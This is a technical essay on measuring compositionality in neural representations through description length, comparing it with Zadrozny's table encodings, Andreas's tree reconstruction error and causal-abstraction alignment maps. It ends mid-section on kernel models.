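# Lookup Tables Inside Neural Semantics Functions: When Compression Measures of Compositionality Detect Memorization

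## What a compression definition of compositionality measures

A language or another system of meanings is usually called compositional if the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows the words "blue" and "square", for example, can understand "blue square" on first hearing it. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence apply the same idea to the activity of brains and neural networks, largely because a network that recombines familiar parts should be able to handle combinations that were missing from its training data. They have had trouble measuring compositionality, however. One proposal uses compression, treating a set of activations as compositional to the degree that a short description can rebuild it from discrete parts.

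### Four vectors, made in two ways

Take two colours and two shapes. They form four pairs, and each pair gets a vector of four whole numbers between 0 and 7.

| Pair | Joined vector | Arbitrary vector |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | (3, 1, 5, 0) | (2, 7, 0, 4) |
| red square | (3, 1, 1, 4) | (6, 1, 3, 3) |
| blue circle | (0, 2, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 7, 1) |
| blue square | (0, 2, 1, 4) | (5, 2, 2, 6) |

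In the joined column, red always supplies (3, 1) and blue (0, 2), while circle supplies (5, 0) and square (1, 4). Those four pieces, and the rule that the colour's piece comes before the shape's, are enough to produce the whole column. A reader could also work out the last row from the other three, whereas the first three rows of the arbitrary column provide no information about the fourth.

The vectors are the *representation*, written Z. In practice Z is a large array of N sampled vectors with D coordinates each, such as the activations of one network layer in response to N images. Each pair of words is a *sentence*, and W stands for the sentences that go with the N vectors. In general, a sentence has M words, and each position can hold any of V words. The V^M possible sentences make up the *combinatorial space*. Here V and M are both 2, so there are four possible sentences. The words need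 not belong to any human language.

The *semantics function*, f, turns a sentence into its vector. For the joined column, f can be a rule with four small entries. For the arbitrary column, it must be a *lookup table*, which stores a separate answer for each whole sentence without using the words in it. The table would work just as well if "blue square" were renamed "row four". In a *holistic mapping*, the parts of an expression contribute nothing systematic to its meaning. Idioms are the standard example, since the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" don't explain why "kicked the bucket" means "died".

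A lookup table is a way of computing, while a holistic mapping is a pattern in the data. A table can store the joined column too, row by row, and would give the same output as the rule on those four rows. When the mapping is holistic, there is no such rule, so a table is the only option.

### Description length

The joined column takes fewer bits to describe than the arbitrary one. A number from 0 to 7 takes three bits, so the sixteen numbers in the arbitrary column take 48 bits. The joined column needs only eight numbers, which take 24 bits, plus a little more for the joining instruction.

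*Kolmogorov complexity* extends this count to any object a computer can print. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input, so K(Z|W) is the number of bits needed to produce the vectors from the sentences.

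No algorithm can compute K in general. If a compressor reduces a file to 10,000 bits, the file's complexity is at most about 10,000 bits, but it may be lower. In practice, every estimate of K is a *code length*, the number of bits that one particular method needs to encode the data, and is therefore an upper bound on K.

K also depends on the programming language. Since any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, the values of K(x) in two languages differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, whatever x is. This additive constant is negligible for large objects but can change the result for small ones. The 24 bits that separate the two columns above are the length of three typed characters, and a different choice of language could erase that difference. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) explicitly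 follow the usual convention of dropping such constants, along with terms that grow as the logarithm of the object's length, and they assume that the differences of interest are large enough to remain. The four-row example is therefore too small to test a definition stated in these terms, though it can illustrate one.

Real data contain noise, and the natural description of noisy data is a *two-part code*, which consists of a model followed by the data encoded with the model's help. If the model gives a data point the probability p(x), an efficient code uses −log₂ p(x) bits for it, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The total length is the length of the model plus the sum of these bits over all data points. Elmoznino (2025), in a blog post on the mathematics of compositional structure, gives the example of a long string of ones with a certain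 percentage of zeros scattered through it. Stating the percentage and then encoding the string as if a biased coin had produced it takes fewer bits than listing the position of every zero.

The same post describes a degenerate solution in which a model puts all its probability on exactly the data at hand. This leaves no errors to correct, but the model is now as long as the shortest description of the data, so the total has not fallen. This kind of memorization moves bits from the error part to the model part, and anyone who counts only the errors will wrongly conclude that the total has shrunk.

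### The compositionality ratio

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues count both parts in their definition of "representational compositionality", which appeared in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) and then at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (2025). They object to the usual statement of compositionality partly because it sets no limit on the function that "determines" the meaning, so even an idiom satisfies it. They therefore require the function to be simple, and they measure simplicity by description length.

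They start by assuming that the shortest program for Z has a particular shape. It unpacks a list of sentences, applies f to each one, and corrects whatever f gets wrong. The length of that program is

K(Z) = min [ K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f) ],

where the minimum runs over all choices of p_w, W and f together.

K(p_w) is the description length of the language, meaning the probability distribution from which the sentences come. The description is short when words occur independently of one another and longer when each word restricts the next. For the colours and shapes, it only has to state that there are two positions and two equally likely words at each.

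K(W|p_w) is the number of bits needed to state which sentence goes with which vector. If there are four equally likely sentences, this takes two bits per vector, or 2N bits for a sample of N. Common sentences take fewer bits than rare ones.

K(f) pays for the semantics function. This is where the 24 bits of word pieces or the 48 bits of table go.

K(Z|W,f) is the number of bits needed to correct the predictions of f. The function f returns the mean and standard deviation of a Normal distribution instead of a single vector, and the length of a correction is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the true vector. Corrections are long when f is confidently wrong, or when its prediction is so vague that it hardly favours any vector over another. The coordinates must first be rounded to a finite precision, because an exact real number would take infinitely many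 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues liken this term to the ineffable part of an experience, the part that words leave out.

The *compositionality ratio* divides the whole by the last two terms:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W,f).

The numerator measures how much the representation can express. Without it a constant representation would look excellent, since a trivial f reproduces it perfectly. The denominator is the cost of getting from sentences to vectors. A little algebra makes the behaviour plainer:

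C(Z) = 1 + [ K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) ] / [ K(f) + K(Z|W,f) ].

The ratio is always at least 1, and it is close to 1 only if the function and its errors take many more bits to describe than the language and the sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues interpret a ratio of 1 as a sign that the mapping from sentences to vectors is entirely arbitrary.

In this definition, the shortest program determines p_w, W and f, so the parts are a property of Z rather than an experimenter's choice. This also makes C(Z) intractable, because the search covers every possible language, set of sentences and function. The 2024 paper sketches an estimator, a network that encodes each vector as a discrete sentence and then decodes it, but leaves the implementation to future work. Its reported values of C(Z) come from synthetic representations whose generating program was written for the paper, so the terms could be added up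 directly.

For cases in which the sentences already exist, there is a second version:

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L) = K(Z) / [ K(f^L) + K(Z|W^L, f^L) ].

Here W^L is a fixed set of sentences, such as image captions or the messages that two artificial agents send each other, and f^L comes from the shortest program that prints Z given those sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues used prequential coding to estimate this version for trained networks. This method encodes each data point using a model trained on the earlier ones.

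The two versions can give different values for the same vectors. Suppose we shuffle the sentences at random against the vectors in a large version of the joined column, with hundreds of colours and shapes. C(Z) does not change, because the shortest program still uses the good labels instead of the shuffled ones. C^L(Z) falls, because f^L now has to undo the shuffle. A low C^L(Z) therefore describes the pairing of language and representation, and the representation itself may be perfectly orderly.

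### A table against a list of words

Elmoznino and colleagues illustrate the ratio with several imagined representations, two of which correspond to the two columns of the example. In both, the vectors form tight clusters around a set of centres.

In one case the centres lie far apart at random positions, one for each possible sentence. The function f can pair each centre with its own sentence, so the errors stay small. But because the positions follow no pattern, f has to list all V^M of them, a number that grows exponentially with sentence length. The paper describes this as the most complex mapping possible and concludes that C(Z) would be "extremely low".

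In the other case, every centre is a concatenation of pieces that recur across the centres. f then needs only a list with one vector per word and an instruction to join them. The instruction has a fixed length, and the list has V entries however long the sentences are. With ten words and six-word sentences, the list has ten entries instead of a million. If each position has its own words, as with colours and shapes, it has M × V entries, here sixty. The entries are also shorter, since each holds only one word's share of the D coordinates.

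These growth rates count entries, and the table's size in bits is the number of entries times the bits in each vector. The table's length depends on the number of distinct centres, which reaches V^M because the example stipulates one centre for every sentence. The exponential growth is therefore partly a result of how the example is set up. Random centres have no inner parts for words to name, so the table would be the same length if every centre had a single-word name from a vocabulary of a million.

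Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, reach the same contrast without clusters, by counting one-to-one mappings. Suppose the meanings are the four colour-shape pairs, and four two-symbol codes express them. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match codes to meanings. Eight of these are compositional, because there are two ways to choose which position carries the colour and, at each of the two positions, two ways to assign symbols to values. In the other sixteen, at least one attribute cannot be read off a single position. As the numbers of attributes and values grow, the compositional matches become a vanishing fraction of the total, so specifying one of them takes far fewer bits than specifying an arbitrary match. Ren and colleagues conclude that any compositional mapping has much lower Kolmogorov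 complexity than a typical non-compositional one.

That result covers only the typical case, because some irregular mappings may have short programs. Experiments do support the general trend. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in a toy problem of this sort, the compositional mappings had the shortest codes of all the one-to-one mappings. Neural networks also learned them faster than the holistic ones, and code length and learning time had a correlation above 0.65 across mappings.

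An arbitrary mapping can still score well above 1 on a particular dataset. Suppose we draw a thousand samples, without noise, from the four rows above. Encoding the sentences takes 2,000 bits. Ignoring small fixed terms, the joined column scores (2,000 + 24) / 24, or about 84, and the arbitrary column scores (2,000 + 48) / 48, or about 43. The rule scores higher than the table, as it should. But a lookup table scores extremely low only when it is large compared with the sentences in the sample, and here the table takes 48 bits while the sentences take 2,000.

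Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program uses neural networks for p_w and f, because trained networks tend to settle on simple, compressible solutions despite their many parameters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the same way as the choices of an ideal two-part compressor. A complicated model takes more bits to describe, so the compressor chooses it only when there are enough data points for it to save more bits than that. But a preference for simple solutions does not prevent memorization when the data have no simple solution. Even where structure exists, a network may miss it. In their 2026 paper, Elmoznino and colleagues warn that a flexible network trained to reproduce a single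 image patch can memorize idiosyncratic pixels, and they hold back half of the pixels during training to prevent this.

A network that has memorized a mapping has no visible table whose rows we can count. Its weights take up the same memory whether they hold a rule or a list, and a sample of N vectors can cover at most N of the V^M sentences. This leaves open when an arbitrary mapping receives a low score if f is a neural network and the data are finite.

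## Why an unrestricted combination rule fits every mapping

In mathematical terms, the usual definition of compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) keeps in its 2025 revision, requires only that some function map the structure and the parts' meanings to the meaning of the whole. A function is a set of pairs, each an argument and its value, and the pairs need not follow any formula. A list that maps (red, circle) to (2, 7, 0, 4), (red, square) to (6, 1, 3, 3), and so on through the arbitrary column of the earlier example is therefore a function, just like the rule that joins two pieces.

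The principle does exclude mappings in which replacing a part with another of the same meaning can change the meaning of the whole, because a function cannot return two values for one argument. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, shows that these are the only mappings it excludes. If no two expressions share a meaning, no such replacement is possible, so the assignment is compositional whatever the wholes mean. Both columns of the colour-shape example therefore pass, as long as "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" have four different meanings.

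### A table inside the word meanings

Even a semantics that fails the substitution test can be rewritten so that it passes. In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any semantics can be encoded as a compositional one. He starts with a set S of expressions that combine by concatenation, and a function m that gives each expression any meaning at all. He then constructs a new meaning function μ for which, for all expressions s and t,

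μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

By the first equation, the new meaning of s is itself a function. Applying it to the new meaning of t gives the new meaning of the combination s.t. By the second, anyone can recover the original meaning of s by applying its new meaning to the expression s itself. A list of pairs satisfies both equations:

μ(s) = { ⟨s, m(s)⟩ } ∪ { ⟨μ(t), μ(s.t)⟩ : t in S }.

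Zadrozny's example is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. In a language that contains only "high", "wall", "seas", "high wall" and "high seas", the new meaning of "high" is a list with three entries. One entry holds the ordinary meaning of "high". The other two map the new meaning of "wall" to that of "high wall", and the new meaning of "seas" to that of "high seas". Applying this list to the new meaning of "seas" returns the new meaning of "high seas", which contains the ordinary meaning, "open sea". The idiom becomes compositional because the list for "high" has a separate entry for every word that can follow it.

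Zadrozny himself calls the construction a "big table" and an extreme example of defining a function by cases. Requiring the meaning function to be computable does not rule out the table, because a machine that can list the expressions and their original meanings can also print the table. The same construction would even make the meaning of every sentence a function of the meanings of its letters.

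For the arbitrary column, the new meaning of "red" is a list with two entries, (2, 7, 0, 4) for "circle" and (6, 1, 3, 3) for "square", and the meaning of "blue" lists the other two rows. The combination rule is very short because it only applies the first word to the second. All 48 bits of the table are now in the word meanings, so someone who inspected only the rule would miss them. Moving the bits there does not lower the compositionality ratio's K(f) term, which covers both the word meanings and the combination rule.

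Linguists and philosophers objected that the theorem proves less than it seems to. Kazmi and Pelletier (1998) made two criticisms, which Lappin and Zadrozny answer in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. The first is that μ replaces the original meanings with functions, so it may be compositional but it is not a semantics of the original language. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists have long raised meanings to functions in this way, for example by treating a proper name as a set of sets instead of a person. The second criticism is that the identity map, which sends each expression to itself, is also compositional, and applying m to its output recovers every original meaning, yet nobody would call it a theory of meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that the identity map returns only words, while the functions that μ assigns contain the meanings.

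Westerståhl objects that the construction avoids the hard cases. "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in the same circumstances, but "He whistles" can naturally follow only the first. If meanings are truth conditions, this is a failure of substitution and a real argument against compositionality. Zadrozny's encoding gives the two sentences different lists as their meanings, and the problem, in Westerståhl's words, "disappeared for no interesting reason". He adds that a much simpler trick has the same effect, which is to make the pair ⟨a, m(a)⟩ the new meaning of each expression a. No two expressions then share a meaning, so the assignment is automatically compositional. Since this trick is obviously trivial, he argues, the longer proof shows nothing of interest about compositionality either.

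Lappin and Zadrozny respond with a further theorem that, in a variant of the encoding with an end-of-expression marker, two expressions receive the same new meaning whenever each can replace the other everywhere without changing any original meaning. Two expressions with the same original meaning still receive different new meanings if swapping them changes the meaning of some sentence. Lappin and Zadrozny point out that any compositional function would have to give such expressions different meanings.

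Both sides accept that the encoding exists, but they disagree about whether it must respect the meanings speakers already give to the parts. That requirement is reasonable for English, where "high" had a meaning before anyone built the table. It is much harder to impose on the sentences that describe a network's activations, because whoever fits the semantics function is free to choose the word meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still cites Zadrozny's result for the view that the usual formal versions of the principle of compositionality appear to rule out no analyses.

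### One idiom among a thousand sentences

Zadrozny's remedy in 1994 was to restrict the meaning function to some class, such as polynomials. He noted in passing that polynomials are also more compact than functions defined by cases. In 2000, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* turned that remark into a definition, which keeps the old principle of compositionality and adds that the semantics must be the shortest one that satisfies it.

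Zadrozny's example has 10 verbs and 100 nouns, which form 1,000 two-word sentences. A verb v with a noun n means "action v, object n". The only exception is "kick bucket", which means "action die, object nil". He measures length in symbols instead of bits.

A semantics in the style of the 1994 theorem needs three tables. The verb table has 10 entries of 9 symbols each, and the noun table has 100 entries of the same size. The third table lists the result of every combination in 1,000 entries of 29 symbols each, bringing the total to 29,990 symbols. This semantics is compositional, and it treats "kick bucket" like every other sentence, since every sentence has its own entry in the third table.

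To find something shorter, Zadrozny writes the sentences and their meanings as a grammar. The first version has one 18-symbol rule per sentence, or 18,000 symbols. A greedy algorithm then looks for words that can share a class, and at each step it makes the merge that shortens the grammar most. Merging two ordinary verbs replaces 200 rules (3,600 symbols) with merged rules. Merging two nouns removes only 20 rules (360 symbols), because each noun occurs with just ten verbs, so the verbs merge first. "Kick" is a slightly worse candidate than the other nine verbs because "kick bucket" needs its own rule.

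After that, the result depends on how strictly the algorithm treats exceptions. If a merge must replace every occurrence of the merged words, neither "kick" nor "bucket" can ever join its class. If it may leave some occurrences alone, one of them can join. Zadrozny writes out four final grammars, and his symbol counts give these totals:

| Word outside the main rule | Sentences under the main rule | Total symbols |
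|---|---|---|
| both "kick" and "bucket" | 891 | 294 |
| "bucket" only | 990 | 283 |
| "kick" only | 900 | 283 |
| neither | 1,000 | 262 |

All four grammars are about a hundred times shorter than the tables. The last is the shortest, but it overgeneralizes, because it gives "kick bucket" a literal meaning as well as the idiomatic one. The totals leave out the program that reads the grammar, since that program is the same length in every case. Each grammar stores the idiom in one rule of 18 symbols, so the exception adds to the length.

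Zadrozny's final definition handles the exception differently, by not requiring the meaning function to cover every sentence. A function is a compositional semantics for a set of sentences if the meaning of each combination it covers is a function of the meanings of the parts, if the function is the shortest such encoding, and if no other function that meets these two conditions has a larger domain. Zadrozny begins with a rule for ordinary verbs and nouns, then extends it to all nouns, including "bucket". Extending it to "kick" as well would bring in "kick bucket" and give it the wrong meaning, so he leaves "kick" out. He concludes that this gives a formal basis for saying that "kick" is idiomatic and "bucket" is not.

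That conclusion depends on which class Zadrozny chose to extend. The grammar that sets aside only "kick" and the grammar that sets aside only "bucket" are both 283 symbols long. Extending the rule to all verbs instead of all nouns would have made "bucket" the idiomatic word and covered 990 sentences instead of 900. If a larger domain means more sentences, that choice meets the third condition better. His version also leaves out 99 sentences in which "kick" has its ordinary meaning.

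The definition also lets a semantics become shorter by covering fewer sentences, since a sentence outside the domain adds nothing to the length. This matters more for lookup tables. The definition favours both a short semantics and a large domain, but does not specify how many extra symbols are acceptable for covering one more sentence. Zadrozny suggests comparing semantics by both length and domain size. The compositionality ratio avoids the problem because it requires a description of every vector in Z, so an idiom lengthens either the semantics function or its list of corrections.

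### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures how well the best compositional approximation fits, without measuring any lengths. His method assumes that the experimenter already knows the parts of each input and how they nest, a structure he calls the input's *derivation*. The derivation of a red circle is the pair ⟨red, circle⟩, and the derivations of more complex inputs have pairs within pairs.

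The experimenter first chooses a distance δ between representations and a composition function, written ∗, which takes two representations and returns one. Each primitive part p then receives an adjustable vector η_p. The approximation ẑ builds a representation for each derivation from the bottom up:

ẑ(p) = η_p for a primitive p, and ẑ(⟨d, d′⟩) = ẑ(d) ∗ ẑ(d′) for a pair.

An optimizer looks for the vectors η that bring these approximations as close as possible to the true representations z₁, …, z_n. The *tree reconstruction error*, or TRE, is the average distance that remains:

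TRE = min over η of (1/n) Σ δ(z_i, ẑ(d_i)).

An error of zero means that the chosen function rebuilds every representation exactly.

Suppose ∗ is addition and δ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For the joined column, let "red" be (3, 1, 0, 0), "blue" (0, 2, 0, 0), "circle" (0, 0, 5, 0) and "square" (0, 0, 1, 4). Every row is then the sum of its two words, and the error is zero. For the arbitrary column, we can choose word vectors that fit the first three rows, but the sum for "blue square" must then be (4, −1, 10, 0). The true vector is (5, 2, 2, 6), so the error is 1 + 3 + 8 + 6 = 18. Other word vectors can spread this error over the rows but cannot reduce the total. The TRE is therefore 18/4 = 4.5, so with addition the measure distinguishes the arbitrary column from the joined one.

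The separation disappears if ∗ can be any function. Andreas states in Remark 2 that when every input has its own derivation, some composition function always brings the error to zero. For inputs made of two primitives, we can prove this by giving each primitive a different vector, so that every pair of primitives corresponds to a different pair of vectors. We then define ∗ on each pair of vectors as the true representation of the input with the corresponding derivation. No two inputs share a derivation, so no pair of vectors receives two values. Every approximation now equals its target, so every distance is zero.

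In the arbitrary column, we can assign each word a vector that serves only as a serial number: (1, 0, 0, 0) for "red", (2, 0, 0, 0) for "blue", (3, 0, 0, 0) for "circle" and (4, 0, 0, 0) for "square". The composition function returns (2, 7, 0, 4) for "red" and "circle", (6, 1, 3, 3) for "red" and "square", and so on, which gives a TRE of zero. The lookup table is now inside the combination rule, whereas Zadrozny's 1994 encoding put it inside the words.

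With deeper nesting, the remark needs a further condition. Andreas's proof uses the true representation of each part as an input to ∗. If two different parts have the same representation but produce different wholes when combined with the same third part, ∗ would have to return two outputs for the same input. This is Westerståhl's substitution failure, and no composition function can remove it. This exception is little help in practice, because real-valued activations for different inputs are rarely identical.

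Fitting every mapping exactly also requires each input to have its own derivation. If a thousand noisy vectors share the sentence "red circle", a table can return only one prediction for all of them, so their scatter around it remains as error. A compositional rule leaves the same error, so the error can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Restricting the function or charging for it

Andreas concludes that some advance commitment to a restricted composition function is "essentially inevitable". In two of his experiments, the function is addition. In a third, where artificial agents send each other short strings of characters, it is θ ∗ θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′, where the optimizer can adjust the matrices A and B. This function can move characters to other positions in the message but cannot replace them with different ones, so it cannot encode an arbitrary table.

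A restricted function can pick out real idioms. Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text, then computed how far each phrase lay from the sum of two fitted word vectors. The phrases with the lowest error included "application form" and "research project", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg". The errors correlated at −0.34 with human ratings of the phrases' compositionality, which is the expected direction but leaves much of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

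However, the measure counts any regularity outside the chosen class as irregular. Addition ignores order, for example, so it gives the same result for a green square with a blue triangle as for a green triangle with a blue square. Zadrozny had found a sharper case in ordinary numerals. Suppose we build a numeral by placing a digit in front of a shorter numeral, as in 3 followed by 47. The value of the whole is the digit times a power of ten, plus the value of the rest. This rule is regular, but the power of ten depends on how many digits the rest has, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer for numerals of every length. A polynomial does exist if we read the numerals backwards, so anyone who allowed only polynomials would reject the correct reading and accept the backwards one.

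A class of functions can also be too broad even if it looks restrictive. Zadrozny notes that polynomials of unlimited degree can reproduce any values on a finite set of expressions, so requiring polynomials without limiting their degree rules out no finite table.

The compression definition instead allows any function as f and counts the function's description length against it. An unexpected but regular rule can then score well if it has a short program, and nobody has to guess in advance whether the brain or the network adds, concatenates or does something else. The rule for numerals would need a few extra symbols to count digits. The ratio also addresses a weakness Andreas found in his own measure. Among 100 pairs of agents he trained to communicate, many of the languages with low error came from poor strategies, such as sending the same message whatever the speaker saw. The ratio's numerator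 keeps such a constant message from scoring well.

This approach gives up direct measurement. With a fixed, differentiable composition function, an experimenter can run gradient descent and report the remaining error, but the length of f can only be bounded from above. The compression definition also no longer excludes tables outright, so short ones can still score well, as in the four-row example. If an estimator omits the length of f or gets it badly wrong, Remark 2 applies again in full.

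### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers have met the same difficulty in *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate value, such as whether two inputs are equal. The researcher looks for a place in the network's activations that holds this value, replaces the activations there with those from a different input, and lets the network finish. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm's output would after the same replacement. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

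The intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first applies an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. One block of these coordinates is supposed to hold the value. Most studies use only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, for any algorithm for a task and any neural network that solves the task perfectly, there is an alignment map that makes the algorithm fit the network.

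The proof makes five assumptions. The inputs can be listed one by one, and every layer keeps them all distinct. In every layer, some pattern of activations can produce each possible output. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it solves the task. Keeping inputs distinct plays the same role as the separate derivations in Andreas's remark: if every input has a distinct representation, a sufficiently flexible function can map it to anything. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

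The experiments compared three kinds of map: the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map, and a flexible invertible neural network. One task was to decide whether, among four short vectors, the first two and the last two were either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. In a small network trained on this task, linear maps for algorithms that compute these equalities became substantially less accurate in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate values were no longer easy to find there. The flexible maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. They also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

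The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm detects which name is repeated as the giver and returns the other. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet when Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible maps to randomly initialized models, the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy at every model size. These random models do not solve the task, so the experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. The apparent algorithm must have come largely from the map.

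Fitting sometimes failed. On the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first input vector and then computes the answer stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy with all three kinds of map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the flexible map was too small for that case. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map with lower accuracy and a complex one with higher accuracy. They point out that researchers had the same argument earlier about *probes*, small models trained to read information out of a network's activations, because a complex probe can memorize the answers. One proposal was to measure a probe's description length, which penalizes complexity instead of forbidding it. Researchers can also check a map without measuring its complexity, by testing it on new data.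 When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low.

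## How a neural network stores a table, and what its weights cost to describe

Andreas remarks that for every mapping, some composition function fits it without error. Such a function is easy to build as a neural network. In the arbitrary column of the colour-shape example, four pairs of words go with four patternless vectors. A network for this column has one input for each word, which equals 1 if the word is in the sentence and 0 otherwise, and one *hidden unit* for each whole sentence. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias. It outputs this sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

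| Hidden unit | red | blue | circle | square | Bias | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | (2, 7, 0, 4) |
| red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (6, 1, 3, 3) |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | (0, 5, 7, 1) |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (5, 2, 2, 6) |

For the sentence "red circle", the first unit computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The second and third units each match only one word, so they compute 1 − 1 = 0. The last unit matches neither word and gets −1, which becomes 0. The network multiplies each unit's output by that unit's output weights and adds up the results. Only the first unit is active, and its output is 1, so the sum equals its output weights, (2, 7, 0, 4). For sentences of M words, a bias of −(M − 1) keeps a unit at zero unless all M words match.

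This network has 36 parameters: 16 input weights, 4 biases and 16 output weights. If each of the M positions has its own V words, a table for S sentences has S × (MV + 1 + D) parameters, because each sentence needs its own hidden unit, with MV input weights, a bias and D output weights. A network that adds word vectors needs no hidden units, because each word connects directly to the D outputs. This takes MV × D weights, or 16 in the example. Joining is a special case of adding in which each word has non-zero weights only for its own share of the coordinates, so the joined column uses at most 8 of the 16. As with description length, only the table's parameter count grows with the number of sentences.

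A network can also combine the two designs. Suppose the joined column keeps its first three rows, but "blue square" now means (5, 2, 2, 6) instead of (0, 2, 1, 4). The network can still sum the word vectors for every pair, and one hidden unit active only for "blue square" can add the difference, (5, 0, 1, 2). Zadrozny's "kick bucket" would likewise need one extra unit. Each further exception adds another unit, and when every sentence has its own unit, the network contains a complete table.

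The training data do not determine how much of an answer comes from the rule and how much from the stored exceptions. In the original joined column, the word vectors could supply all of (3, 1, 5, 0) for "red circle", or they could supply half and a dedicated unit could supply the rest. The two networks give the same output for all four sentences if every sentence has its unit. Their outputs differ only when a sentence is missing from the training data and therefore has no unit.

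### How much a network can store

The hand-built table holds 48 bits of answers in 36 parameters, or about 1.3 bits per parameter. Trained networks can store more per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the storage capacity of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by training them on random text that has no rules to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so one token carries 11 bits and one sequence carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized.

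As the training set grew, the amount of information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Changing the weights from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the additional digits stored nothing. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

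Other set-ups give different values. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), measured about 2 bits per parameter using synthetic facts, which is also the classical limit for single-layer perceptrons. Their models kept this capacity with 8-bit weights but fell to 0.7 bits per parameter with 4-bit weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range of published estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in a family of small transformers that memorized labels. A network's capacity therefore depends on what it stores and how it was trained, so a single constant gives at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

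Even a rough estimate shows that the network Elmoznino and colleagues used to score a language for 64 objects has far more capacity than a lookup table for that language needs. Each object has two attributes with eight possible values, and each sentence has two words from a vocabulary of eight. There are 64 possible sentences, and identifying one of 64 objects takes six bits, so a complete table from sentences to objects takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits. The network turns each word into 64 numbers and passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units to 16 outputs, one for each attribute value. It has roughly 103,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold about 370,000 bits, nearly a thousand times the size of the table. At 0.8 bits each, they could still hold more than 200 times the size of the table.

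These capacities come from transformers, whereas the scoring network is a plain feedforward one, but the hand-built design shows that the table fits. The first hidden layer can detect the 64 sentences, the second can copy the result, and the output weights can hold the answers. This takes only 64 of the 256 units in each hidden layer. The same network can just as easily implement the rule by carrying each word straight through to its attribute.

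A network's capacity also affects what it learns. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, models memorized individual passages until they were nearly full, and began to improve on new text only as the training set outgrew their capacity. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a full model can save space only by sharing information between examples. A network that could store the 64-object table hundreds of times over does not need to save space. If it learns the rule, it must do so for some other reason, such as that networks learn compositional mappings faster.

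### Memorization when the parts are already separate

Memorization often persists even when the network receives colour and shape as separate inputs. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) shows mathematically why. It studies *kernel models*, which compute a fixed set of features from the input and learn only the weights on those features. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this under some conditions. In the models studied, the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

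For inputs with two components, z₁ and z₂, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output on a training example always has the form

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

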